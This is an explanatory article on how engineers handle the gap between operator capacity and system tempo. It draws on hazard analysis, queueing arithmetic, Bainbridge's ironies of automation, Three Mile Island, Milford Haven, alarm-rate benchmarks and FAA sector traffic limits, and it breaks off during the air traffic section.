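# Hazard-based design for socio-technical systems: how engineers have treated the gap between operator capacity and system tempo

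## Operators, hazards and tempo

A socio-technical system, such as a power station, a hospital ward or a stock exchange, consists of people, organisations and machines whose joint behaviour produces the outcome. Most of these systems depend on operators, people such as pilots, nurses and reactor operators whose job is to monitor the system and act when something goes wrong. Whether they can do that job depends partly on the system's tempo, which is how quickly it changes state and how often it requires a decision. It also depends on operator capacity, which is how many demands a person or team can handle properly in a given time and how quickly they can handle each one. Engineers in many industries have built systems whose tempo exceeds operator capacity, and have then had to find ways of keeping those systems safe.

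The gap between operator capacity and system tempo can be a problem of deadlines or of volume. A deadline problem arises when a single event develops faster than a person can respond. For example, a valve sticks and the pressure reaches the vessel's limit while the operator is still working out which reading to believe. A volume problem arises when no single demand is especially urgent or difficult, but together they are more than anyone can process, as when a reviewer who needs five minutes per file receives a new file every four. The two problems need different remedies, since a second reviewer will clear the backlog of files, but a second person in the control room does very little about a pressure rise that takes three seconds.

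### Hazards and the order of safeguards

Engineers who take seriously the gap between operator capacity and system tempo tend to start from hazards. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) uses the definition given by Nancy Leveson, a pioneer of system safety, in which a hazard is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Two aircraft flying too close together are in a hazardous state even if they miss each other. In hazard-based design, engineers first list such states, then work out what keeps the system out of each one. The definition is deliberately narrow because designers usually have some control over the states their system can get into, but cannot control the weather.

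The older approach is to estimate how often each component fails and then buy better parts. Leveson objects that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety", a point Dobbe puts first among her lessons. A train brake that often jams in the "on" position is unreliable, but it strands passengers without hurting them. A crash near Williston, Florida, in May 2016, which Dobbe also discusses, is an example of the opposite case. A Tesla Model S on its "Autopilot" feature failed to brake for a tractor-trailer crossing the highway, and the driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board acknowledged errors by both drivers, but it also found that the car's control system "was not designed to, and could not, identify the truck", and that the design let a driver disengage from driving for long periods. On that finding, the crash did not require any part to break. A correct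 action that comes too late is also a control error, even if no part breaks, and a hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) looks for such actions.

Once designers have listed the hazards, they try safeguards in a conventional order. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882C*, an older edition of its system safety standard, lists four steps: design for minimum risk, safety devices, warning devices, and finally procedures and training. AcqNotes' *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures*, a guide to the later edition, splits the design step in two and ranks the steps from most to least effective. The designer first tries to remove the hazard by choosing another design or material. If that is not feasible, the designer changes the design to make a mishap less likely or less severe, then adds engineered devices that guard against it. Warnings, procedures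 and training come last. Tempo is one reason for this ranking, because a warning works only if somebody notices it, understands it and acts in time. The last steps therefore use up operator capacity, while the earlier ones mostly don't.

Public health has a longer list. William Haddon, a physician who headed the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, wanted one that would cover every environmental hazard. Haddon, in *Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (1980), named ten strategies:

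1. Prevent the creation of the hazard.
2. Reduce the amount of it.
3. Prevent its release.
4. Modify the rate or spatial distribution of its release.
5. Separate it in time or space from whatever needs protection.
6. Put a material barrier between them.
7. Modify the basic qualities of the hazard.
8. Make the people or things at risk more resistant.
9. Begin to counter the damage already done.
10. Stabilise, repair and rehabilitate.

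(Haddon uses "hazard" for the dangerous thing itself, such as plutonium or a moving vehicle, where Leveson means a state of the system.)

The fourth strategy matters most here. Haddon's examples are brakes, shutoff valves and reactor control rods, which slow a hazard down without removing it, and that can be enough to prevent harm. His clearest case is the astronaut, whose body gains a huge amount of mechanical energy at launch and loses it on return, but is not harmed because the rate of exchange stays below the threshold of injury. *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) reprints a 1973 passage in which he describes the fifth strategy, separation in space or time, as "in a sense" a change in the rate of release. One example is having pedestrians and cars take turns at a crossing. Haddon does not make the comparison, but his reasoning also applies to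 operators, who can make only so many decisions per hour. An operator can handle a hundred alarms as routine work over a day but would be overwhelmed if they all came in one minute.

Haddon warned against using his ten strategies as a formula and did not rank them, but he argued that proven "passive" measures, which need no action from the individual, should have priority over "active" ones, which need a lot of it. His example was electricity, where insulation, fuses and circuit breakers provide nearly all the protection. Some caution is warranted, because his evidence was the general experience of public health agencies and he was then a party to a long American dispute over whether car makers had to provide automatic crash protection. Runyan and Baker came to the same view almost thirty years later, also because passive measures do not rely on people knowing what to do and doing it correctly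 every time.

### Deadlines: time available and time required

For a single event, the margin is the time available before harm occurs minus the time required for people to notice, understand, decide and act. Suppose a cooling fault leaves ten minutes before damage, and the crew needs one minute to notice it, four to understand it, one to decide and two to act. They finish with two minutes to spare, but if the fault is unfamiliar and understanding it takes twice as long, they finish two minutes too late. Averages are a poor guide for this reason, and a careful designer compares a slow response with a fast event.

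In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge held that operators can shut a plant down by hand if it will tolerate several minutes without intervention while they work out what is happening. A failure that runs its course in a few seconds, without warning, needs a reliable automatic response, whatever that costs. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built. In intermediate cases, operators can sometimes "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are second nature. This requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator and enough understanding of the possible failures to be sure the training covers every kind.

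She also addressed responses with too many steps for a person to finish in time. If a response takes fifteen actions of twenty seconds each and must be completed within three minutes, a person can do nine of them, and automation has to do the other six.

### Volume: the queue

Volume needs a little queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. Take one operator who spends 5 minutes on a case and can therefore serve 12 an hour. If cases arrived exactly six minutes apart and each took exactly five, nobody would ever wait. But demands bunch together, and some take much longer than others. In the simplest model with both kinds of randomness, cases arrive at an average rate of λ an hour, the operator can serve μ an hour on average, and the mean wait before the operator starts on a case is λ / (μ(μ − λ)) hours. With μ at 12:

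| Cases arriving per hour | Operator busy | Mean wait | Unfinished 30 minutes after arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 5 min | 5% |
| 9 | 75% | 15 min | 22% |
| 10 | 83% | 25 min | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 55 min | 61% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 115 min | 78% |

At 12 cases an hour the formula has no finite answer, and above 12 the queue grows without limit. Problems start well below that rate. At 10 cases an hour the operator is idle for ten minutes of every hour, and a manager who looks only at idle time will see room for two more cases. The last column links the two forms of the gap. If each case has a half-hour deadline, an operator who could easily meet it for any single case misses it for more than a third of cases at that rate.

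An overload also continues after the surge that caused it has ended. If an operator who can handle 12 cases an hour receives 15 an hour for two hours, about six extra cases pile up. When arrivals drop back to 10 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only two cases an hour and takes three hours to clear.

The model assumes a single operator who takes one case at a time in order of arrival. It also assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short, a few very long), and that no case leaves the queue unserved. The figures are long-run averages, so a shift that starts with an empty queue will do better for a while. If every case took exactly five minutes, the waits would be half as long. Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in an emergency, when one fault sets off many demands at once and the model underestimates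 the waits.

Real operators also change how they work under load. Hollnagel (2023), in *Human factors in control*, gives an example from air traffic control at Langen in Germany. The standard wording of one clearance to an arriving aircraft takes 4.7 seconds to say. The wording controllers actually use takes 3.0 seconds and leaves out the confirmations "identified", "cleared" and "approved". With about 14 transmissions per arrival and 50 arrivals an hour, saving one second on each transmission frees 11 minutes of every hour. If all 700 transmissions were as long as the standard clearance, they would fill roughly 55 minutes of each hour on a single frequency, not counting pilots' readbacks. So the five minutes per case is not a constant, because people shorten it under pressure.

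### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Bainbridge asked how automation, the seemingly obvious answer to both forms of the gap, affects the operators who remain. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can. Operators are left with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails. These cases are rare and hard, and operators no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

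Suppose an operator handles ten cases an hour. Nine take 3 minutes each and one takes 23, for an average of 5 minutes. If a machine takes over the nine short cases, the operator's workload falls by more than half. But the number of cases the operator can handle in an hour also falls, from 12 to fewer than three, because all the remaining cases are difficult.

Physical skills decay without use, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may take over as a beginner when the plant is already behaving abnormally. An experienced process operator brings a plant to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. Knowledge of how the plant works also fades without use. Awareness of its current state takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that operators of manually controlled plants may come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what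 the process is doing. An operator who has just been brought in by an alarm has not had that time, so they either act on very little information or stop to gather more, which increases the time required.

Automation can also reduce the time an operator has to respond, because a controller that compensates for a developing fault can hide it until it is beyond control. The operator is unlikely to spot the fault reliably by watching, since vigilance experiments indicate that even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and uses more variables, the operator cannot check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable.

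In her five-page paper, Bainbridge argues from other people's studies, mostly of process plants and cockpits, and does not measure how large these effects are. Not all the studies she cites count against automation. In one cockpit simulation, control was better with an autopilot when the task was complex, and better by hand when there was only a single loop to control. She adds that frequent alarms at least keep operators in practice. From this she draws her last irony, that the most successful automation, which rarely needs an operator to step in, may need the largest investment in training.

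### Treatments

An engineer who finds a gap between operator capacity and system tempo can give operators more time, reduce the demands on them, improve their displays, keep people in reserve, or automate the response. Modelling the operators' work as a queue gives a rough estimate of how much each option would help.

Engineers can give operators more time by slowing the process, as Haddon's brakes and control rods do, or by detecting trouble earlier. For the operator with 10 cases an hour, extending the deadline from half an hour to an hour cuts the share of late cases from 37% to 14%. A longer deadline will not keep an operator who receives 13 an hour indefinitely from falling behind. Reducing demands works even near saturation, the point at which the operator has no capacity for another demand. Cutting the load from 11 cases an hour to 10 reduces the mean wait from 55 minutes to 25.

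A better display shortens the time people need to understand a case, and cognitive work analysis, a framework for designing work around the constraints on it, is one way to develop such a display. If 11 cases arrive an hour, cutting handling time from 5 minutes to 4 reduces the mean wait from 55 minutes to 11. Keeping the old display and adding a second operator to the same queue reduces it to less than a minute and a half. Each operator is then idle more than half the time, which organisations find hard to defend. Resilience engineering, which studies how systems keep working when events go beyond what anyone planned for, is much concerned with this kind of slack.

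When a failure takes three seconds and nobody can slow it, the remaining option is to automate the response. This is easiest when stopping the system is simple and inexpensive, and Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown in those cases. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so its designers must decide what the automation will stabilise and what it will hand to the pilots. The ironies of automation that Bainbridge describes apply to whatever they hand over.

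Organisations also tend to use up the benefit of any improvement by adding work. Hollnagel cites Larry Hirschhorn's "law of stretched systems", which holds that organisations use any improvement to reach a new intensity and tempo. The operator with the better display, for example, takes 4 minutes a case and can comfortably handle 11 cases an hour. If the organisation therefore sends 14, the mean wait is 56 minutes, a minute longer than with the old display.

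## Control rooms: guaranteed response time and limits on alarms

Nuclear plants and refineries face both forms of the gap because a single fault limits the time operators have to respond and also sets off alarms on everything connected to the failed part. The nuclear industry has worked mostly on the time limit, by designing plants that stay safe for at least half an hour without operator action. Refineries and chemical plants have focused more on reducing the number of alarms. Both problems occurred in the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

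### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant opened to let pressure out of the reactor's cooling system, as it should have, and then failed to close. Water escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Emergency pumps started automatically and could have replaced the lost water, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to under 100. They had seen the water level rise in the pressuriser, the tank that controls the system's pressure, and from years of habit they tried to keep it from filling up. Much of the core was left uncovered and overheated. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had left the pumps at full flow, even with the valve stuck open.

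The control room gave the operators little help. The panel light for the valve showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. The alarm printer ran more than an hour behind and at one point jammed. Several instruments went off their scales, and some key indicators were on the back of the panel. Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had recognised during design that too many alarms would be dangerous, but it never resolved the problem or systematically checked how well the room would work in a serious accident. The President's Commission thought the room might be adequate for normal operation.

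An alarm flood, a burst of alarms that arrives faster than an operator can read and act on it, explains some of the confusion in the first minutes, but not why the leak went on for over two hours. An earlier incident at the Davis-Besse plant in September 1977 is more useful for explaining the delay. The same type of valve stuck open there, pressure fell while the pressuriser level rose, and the operators also interfered with the emergency pumps. They closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, so its fuel gave off far less heat and the mistake had no serious consequences. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, warned in an internal memorandum that at full power the core might well have lost its water. Neither the company nor the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) told other plants what operators should do.

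Two crews had misread the same pair of instruments in the same way, which suggested that the cause lay more in the design and the training than in the individuals. The NRC afterwards required plants to review their control rooms and to install a display of the few variables that show whether the core is safe. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms. Under the older, event-based procedures, a crew had to identify the accident before it could find the matching instructions. With symptom-based procedures, it can act on falling pressure before it knows the cause, which shortens the time required to respond.

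### Half an hour without the operators

German reactor designers had already taken a different approach in the 1970s, when they adopted the 30-minute criterion. It requires automatic systems to control any accident in the plant's design basis (the list of events the plant must withstand) for the first half hour without manual action. Operators may act sooner, but the safety analysis does not rely on their doing so.

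Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, but the 30-minute figure is still used elsewhere. The Dutch nuclear regulator, ANVS, uses it in *Handreiking VOBK* (2025), a draft guideline for new plants. Applicants must justify any operator action that the design needs within 30 minutes of the initiating event. International Atomic Energy Agency standards specify only a "sufficiently long" period, so the Dutch draft takes its figure from the reference levels of the Western European regulators' association. The guideline is not legally binding, and applicants may show equivalent safety in another way.

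American practice has been to calculate a time for each action. The American Nuclear Society (ANS) set out how in *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984), a standard for deciding whether designers may leave an action to operators or must automate it or redesign the system. The figures in the 1994 edition depend on how often engineers expect the event, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions*, set them out:

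| Expected frequency per reactor-year | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act, with n manipulations | Total with one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 or more | 5 | 1 + n | 7 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10 | 3 + n | 14 |
| 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | 20 | 5 + n | 26 |

A manipulation is one discrete step, such as turning a switch. The times are longer for rarer events, presumably because crews have less practice in recognising them, and do not depend on how fast the event develops. They come from simulator measurements that the Electric Power Research Institute and Westinghouse sponsored in 1984. The measurements were pooled across several plants, and the times were set at the 95 percent level, so about one response in twenty would take longer.

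Lee and colleagues, who work for a Korean firm that designs nuclear plants, think Korean safety analyses assume too long a delay before operators act. For every accident other than loss of coolant, the analyses assume that operators do nothing for 30 minutes. A later assumed response makes the calculated accident worse and leaves less margin to the legal limits. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that draws coolant out of the reactor system during normal operation. For the American design on which the Korean plants are based, the NRC accepted operator action after 10 minutes.

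The minimum time in that comparison also depends heavily on how the break is classified. The American analysis put the break in the middle row of the table, where the ANS minimum is 14 minutes, so the accepted 10 minutes was below the standard. The Korean analyses put the same break in the top row, where the minimum is 7 minutes. Lee and colleagues want the ANS times used instead of the flat 30 minutes, though they concede that someone would first have to verify them for Korean plants.

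Neither approach would have prevented the damage at Three Mile Island. The emergency pumps started automatically, so the plant met the intent of the 30-minute criterion, but the operators then reduced the pumps' flow. A guaranteed half hour removes the need to act quickly but does not stop operators from acting, and a crew surrounded by alarms is under some pressure to do something. Designers could lock the automatic response in place for the first 30 minutes, but then a crew could not intervene even if it correctly saw that the automation was making things worse.

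### Showing that people can do it in time

Suppose a leak falls in the middle row of the table. The first alarm comes 2 minutes after the pipe breaks, and calculations of pressure and water level show that damage begins at 24 minutes unless the operators close two valves. The time available from the alarm is therefore 22 minutes. The time required is 15 minutes (10 for diagnosis and 3 + 2 for action), which leaves a margin of 7 minutes.

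Suppose engineers decide that the leak is rarer and belongs in the bottom row. The time required becomes 20 + 5 + 2 = 27 minutes, and the margin is minus 5. The designer can no longer rely on the crew, even though the pipe, valves and crew haven't changed. An instant alarm would recover only 2 minutes. A narrower section of pipe that halved the leak rate would help much more. If the times to alarm and damage both doubled, the alarm would come at 4 minutes and damage would begin at 48, so the time available would be 44 minutes and the margin 17. The designer could also have the valves close automatically.

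A plant then has to show that its own crews can match the calculated times. Under the current edition of the ANS standard, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), this includes validating each time requirement and tracking it afterwards. Tracking matters because plants change. Raising the reactor's power also raises the heat left in the fuel after shutdown, so an action that once had 7 minutes to spare may no longer have any.

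*Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (Kolaczkowski, 2007), guidance for the NRC on actions during a fire, treats feasibility and reliability as separate things to demonstrate. An action is feasible if a crew can do it in the time available, with the instruments that still work and along a route that isn't full of smoke. It is reliable if crews can do it repeatedly, including slower crews and those that start from a bad position. In a typical demonstration, a crew responds to the fault on a simulator while a colleague walks and times the route to any valve outside the control room.

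If five crews take 11, 12, 12, 14 and 19 minutes to deal with the leak, the average is 13.6 minutes, well within the 22 available, but the slowest crew has only 3 minutes left. Even that crew's time is weak evidence of how slow crews can be, because if one crew in twenty is too slow, a sample of five will include none of the slow crews about 77 percent of the time. Crews in a demonstration also know that something is about to go wrong, so they may respond faster than they would in normal operation.

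The NRC considered for two decades whether to make plants automate more of these actions. Its 1982 assessment, summarised in NRC's *Item B-17*, assumed that trained operators fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period of an accident and once in 1,000 later. It assumed that automatic controls fail once in 10,000 attempts. Half the early actions and a fifth of the later ones would become automatic. The assessment estimated that this would cost $72 million for 143 plants and avoid 7,800 man-rem of public radiation dose (a man-rem is a unit of dose summed over everyone exposed).

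The benefit looks too low even on the NRC's own assumptions. Its staff estimated the risk from operator error, then multiplied the saving by the share of actions that operators perform, although the estimate already covered only operators' actions. Without that multiplication, the benefit is about 38,000 man-rem, nearly five times the staff's figure. The staff warned that a better analysis might move their score by one or two orders of magnitude in either direction. In 2000 the agency closed the issue with no new requirement, judging that better training, plant-specific simulators, symptom-based procedures and a plant-by-plant risk review had dealt with the concern.

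### Passive plants and the 72-hour grace period

The grace period is the time after a disturbance during which a plant stays safe with no human action. Designers of newer reactors have tried to extend it from minutes to days. Westinghouse claims 72 hours for its AP1000, a pressurised water reactor now in service in China and the United States. In an accident, steam condenses on the inner wall of a steel containment vessel, and water from a tank on the roof runs down the outside and carries the heat away. Gravity moves the water, so the system needs no pumps or outside power.

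The length of the grace period depends largely on how much water the tank holds. Fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down, and a day later a reactor of the AP1000's size still gives off about 20 megawatts. Evaporating a tonne of boiling water absorbs about 2.3 gigajoules, so removing 20 megawatts of heat takes a little over 30 tonnes an hour, or roughly 2,300 tonnes in three days. The fuel gives off more heat in the first hours, so the plant needs more water then. The roof tank holds nearly 3,000 tonnes. After 72 hours somebody has to refill it, but by then the plant needs much less water than at the start, and people have had three days to arrange a supply.

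The draft from ANVS, the Dutch regulator, follows an international scale that sorts passive designs into four grades. The most passive designs, such as a wall, have nothing to start and no moving parts. The least passive run on gravity or stored pressure once a signal has opened a valve. The draft would have designers assume that one component fails in the less passive grades, including the starting signal in the least passive. Much of the AP1000's equipment is in the least passive grade, which is still a large improvement on a pump that has to keep running for three days.

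The ANVS draft also contains a 72-hour figure, but it is the minimum time that the draft asks a site's supplies to sustain its safety functions, with a target of seven days. A site with diesel generators and three days of fuel could meet the minimum even if it needed people at the controls throughout. No AP1000 has yet had to rely on its claimed grace period in a real accident, so the evidence for it comes from calculations and from tests on components and scale models. Westinghouse has already had to correct one of those calculations, which overestimated how much condensed steam would drain back into a cooling tank inside the containment. The company added drainage to catch more of it.

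### From minutes to error probabilities

Whether a margin of 7 minutes is acceptable depends on how often crews would use it up. Human reliability analysis, the branch of risk assessment that estimates how often people fail at a task, converts the available time into a probability of failure. Analysts usually split a response into diagnosis and action. They subtract the time needed for action from the time available, then estimate the probability that a crew will take longer than the remainder to reach the right diagnosis. They add a smaller probability of a slip in carrying out the action, such as turning the wrong switch.

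The best-known curve for diagnosis comes from Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann's 1983 handbook for the NRC. It puts the chance that a control-room crew still lacks a diagnosis at 1 in 10 when 10 minutes have passed since the alarm, 1 in 100 at 20 minutes, 1 in 1,000 at 30 minutes and 1 in 10,000 at an hour. In the first version of the leak example, the crew has 22 minutes and needs 5 to act. That leaves 17 for diagnosis, for which the curve gives a failure probability of about 2 in 100. Ten extra minutes would cut this to 2 in 1,000, which gives a regulator who accepts the curve a strong reason to require them.

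Swain and Guttmann had very little data and relied largely on expert judgement, because serious accidents were too rare to supply statistics and most of the urgent actions were already automatic. Later analysts grouped similar actions and fitted curves to data from simulator exercises. This was an improvement, but the stress of a real accident is hard to reproduce in a simulator. It is also unclear how far curves from panels of dials and switches apply to digital control rooms, where an operator may have to move between several screens to find one reading.

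Simulator data are weakest for the long delays that matter most. Suppose measurements show that 95 percent of crews diagnose a fault within 20 minutes, and an analyst fits a lognormal distribution, a common choice for response times. A curve with a median of 8.8 minutes fits that result, and so does a wider one with a median of 5.4 minutes. Under the first curve, the probability that a crew still hasn't diagnosed the fault at 60 minutes is about 1 in 16,000. Under the second, it is about 1 in 800. Data from a few dozen crews might be enough to choose between the two medians, but not to show whether crews follow either curve out to 60 minutes, because confirming a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

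A more basic objection, illustrated by Three Mile Island, is that a crew with a wrong diagnosis may not get closer to the right one as time passes. Read literally, Swain and Guttmann's curve would put the chance of missing the stuck valve for 2 hours and 22 minutes at less than 1 in 10,000. The handbook has ways to adjust for a misleading indicator, but analysts have to know about the indicator first. Time-based curves are more believable when the instruments work and the procedures fit the fault, because the crew can then use extra time to find the right diagnosis.

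### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994 an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. One control valve then stayed shut while the control system showed it as open. Operators kept feeding a vessel that could not drain, and liquid eventually overflowed into the flare system, which is meant to burn off gas. A corroded pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited and exploded about five hours after the storm. Nobody died, but 26 people had minor injuries.

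Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, an average of one every 2.4 seconds. Even if the two operators had divided them perfectly, each would have had less than 5 seconds to notice an alarm, understand it, decide what to do and do it. The number of alarms made their response less effective, according to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, which also criticizes control displays that gave no overview of the process. An overview might have shown material going into the vessel and none coming out. Displays built around this kind of balance between inflow and outflow are one product of cognitive work analysis.

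As at Three Mile Island, the alarm flood came only at the end of a long event. The operators had hours to notice the blocked vessel or shut the unit down, and HSE criticised the attempts to keep it running. It also found that the refinery had modified the plant without assessing the possible consequences. Fewer alarms in the final 11 minutes would have helped, but a quiet alarm system would have helped more earlier in the day, when the operators had more time to act and a few meaningful alarms could have stood out.

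### How many alarms an operator can handle

The IChemE, the British professional body for chemical engineers, lists among its lessons from Milford Haven that the total number of alarms should not exceed what the operator at the control board can effectively monitor. Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association (EEMUA), which first appeared in 1999, turned that idea into figures:

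| Average alarm rate in steady operation | EEMUA's judgement |
|---|---|
| More than 1 a minute | Very likely unacceptable |
| 1 every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| 1 every 5 minutes | Manageable |
| Fewer than 1 every 10 minutes | Very likely acceptable |

EEMUA considers fewer than 10 alarms in the 10 minutes after a major upset manageable, unless several need a complicated response. It considers 20 to 100 hard to cope with, and above 100 it expects that the operator will probably stop using the alarm system. The final rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 alarms in 10 minutes.

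The American standard ISA-18.2 and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, use similar numbers. They treat about 6 alarms an hour as acceptable for one operator and about 12 as the most that is manageable. Their target is for fewer than 1 percent of 10-minute periods to contain more than 10 alarms. By the queue arithmetic, an operator can keep up with 12 alarms an hour only if most of them take much less than 5 minutes each.

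These benchmarks rest on rather thin evidence. Matthew Bransby and Jim Jenkinson surveyed British control rooms for HSE in the 1990s and collected operators' own accounts of what they could handle. EEMUA drew on that work and its members' experience. Nobody ran a trial comparing accidents at plants with 6 alarms an hour and plants with 30. The figures also give every alarm equal weight, although one may need a glance and another a phone call and a walk across the site. They are most useful for spotting a system in serious trouble. A plant with 300 alarms an hour has a problem wherever the true limit lies, but the case for preferring 6 an hour to 9 is much weaker.

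Many plants have far exceeded these limits. An often-reprinted comparison by Matrikon, which sold alarm-management software, gave averages of about 1,200 alarms a day in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. One alarm every 10 minutes would be 144 a day. Peak rates ranged from 180 to 350 alarms in 10 minutes. These figures date from the 2000s and come from a vendor whose customers may have had worse alarm systems than most. Plants rarely publish their alarm logs, and no comparably broad survey from 2025 or 2026 is available to show how much has improved since.

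### Deciding what deserves an alarm

Reducing the rate starts with a review called alarm rationalisation. A team of operators and engineers asks what the operator should do about each alarm. If the answer is "nothing", the signal may go into a log or onto a display, but it should not sound an alarm. For each remaining alarm, the team records the likely cause, the right response, the consequence of ignoring it and the time before that consequence occurs. IChemE also concluded from Milford Haven that plants should document the necessary response to every alarm.

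An alarm must be set to leave the operator enough time to respond. Suppose the level in a tank can rise by 2 centimetres a minute, the tank overflows at 300 centimetres, and an operator needs 15 minutes to find the cause and stop the inflow. The alarm must sound at 270 centimetres or below. Setting it at 250 would allow 25 minutes, but if the level often rises to 255 in normal running, the operator will get many alarms that need no action and will learn to ignore them. A steadier level or a bigger tank would make it easier to give the operator enough time without causing needless alarms.

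The team then sets each alarm's priority by the severity of the consequence and the time left to prevent it. Guidelines usually recommend giving about 5 percent of alarms high priority, 15 percent medium and 80 percent low. An engineer who reviews alarms one at a time may think each deserves high priority, but if most alarms are ranked high, the ranking doesn't help an operator facing many at once decide which to handle first.

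Engineers also suppress alarms according to the state of the plant, because priorities alone would not have made 275 alarms readable in 11 minutes. When a pump stops, for instance, flow and pressure fall downstream and a tank begins to empty. Each change may trigger an alarm, but the operator needs only the one for the pump, so the control system can hold back the others while the pump is off. This works well for planned shutdowns and common failures, where engineers know in advance which alarms will follow.

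But suppression depends on the control system identifying the plant's state correctly. At Three Mile Island the only direct indication for the relief valve reflected the command to close it, and at Milford Haven the control system showed a shut valve as open. Suppression logic based on either signal could have hidden the alarms that contradicted it. Designers can reduce this risk by having the system measure the valve's actual position, or check the flow through it, before it suppresses any alarms.

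### Slow physics and known disturbances

Designers can create a grace period by adding water to absorb heat before it does damage. The AP1000's three days come mostly from a large tank and fuel that cools with time. Some processes have no equivalent. A chemical reaction that runs away in seconds is hard to slow once it has started, so engineers rely on automatic shutdown or choose another reaction. A refinery could in principle use larger vessels, which fill more slowly, but they would also hold more flammable material that could escape if something broke.

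Both answers also depend on a list of disturbances, and Three Mile Island shows how such a list can fail. A federal study in 1974 had found that small leaks like the one in 1979 were much more likely than the large pipe breaks on which reactor licensing concentrated, and could be as harmful. The NRC made no systematic use of the study. During licensing, the owners had told the regulator that even after a large break, hydrogen would take weeks to reach a significant concentration in the containment building, and the regulator agreed. After the small leak in 1979, enough hydrogen collected within 10 hours to burn or explode, and the pressure in the building rose by 28 pounds per square inch. The estimate of the time available was too long by a factor of dozens because it assumed a large break.

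Alarm rationalisation has the same weakness, and a team can review only a limited number of cases. Reviewing a plant's 2,000 alarms at 10 minutes each takes about 330 hours of meetings, which is feasible. Reviewing the roughly two million possible pairs of those alarms at the same pace would take one team about 330,000 hours, or more than 180 working years. Teams therefore group alarms around the disturbances they expect, such as a pump or power failure. An unexpected combination of alarms reaches the operators unfiltered, and the documented response to each alarm may be wrong when two faults occur together.

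## Air traffic control: holding traffic to what controllers can handle

Air traffic controllers have some say over how much work reaches them, whereas a reactor crew has to deal with whatever the plant does next. Air traffic flow management keeps traffic within what controllers and runways can handle by holding aircraft on the ground before takeoff, or by slowing or rerouting them. People set the tempo in this system, and passengers accept the delays that result.

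### Sectors and their limits

Aviation authorities divide airspace into sectors, blocks of sky that often have a floor and a ceiling. One controller, or a pair, talks to every aircraft in a sector on one radio frequency and passes each to the next sector at the boundary. A sector usually has room for many more aircraft than it can safely take. The limit is normally the controller's workload, because the controller has to know where each aircraft is going, spot pairs that will come too close and tell the pilots what to do.

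The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expresses that limit as a Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP), a number of aircraft for each sector. Software forecasts the traffic and alerts staff when a sector is likely to exceed its number. For more than two decades the number depended on how long an average flight stayed in the sector. The FAA's *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) has the table:

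| Average minutes in sector | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP (aircraft) | 5 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 18 |

A sector that flights cross in 6 minutes has a MAP of 10. Ten aircraft at a time, each staying 6 minutes, comes to 100 an hour, so the controller has 36 seconds for each. The other columns up to 11 minutes give between 34 and 38 seconds. Beyond 11 minutes the MAP stays at 18, so a controller whose flights take 15 minutes to cross has 50 seconds for each. The cap presumably reflects how many aircraft one person can keep track of at once, however little work each one needs.

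The table allows the same 36 seconds for an airliner cruising straight through as for one climbing across three other routes. The FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018), the notice that replaced the table, acknowledged that flight time did not account for a sector's particular workload and complexity, or for changes in them over the years. The flight-time method also left out sectors that controllers often work in combination. The FAA and the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, had developed a model based on workload instead.

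*Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* of the FAA's current order, *Facility Operation and Administration* (2025), no longer allows a sector's number to be read from a table. Local staff can change the baseline number if traffic managers and the controllers' area both agree and record why. They can also adjust it on the day, for example during storms or when a navigation aid fails.

### When the forecast exceeds the number

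Suppose the forecast for the six-minute sector shows 13 aircraft at 3 pm. The FAA recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. The 2014 edition advised acting about an hour before the peak, mainly when the excess would last more than five minutes. Traffic managers can then reduce the load in several ways.

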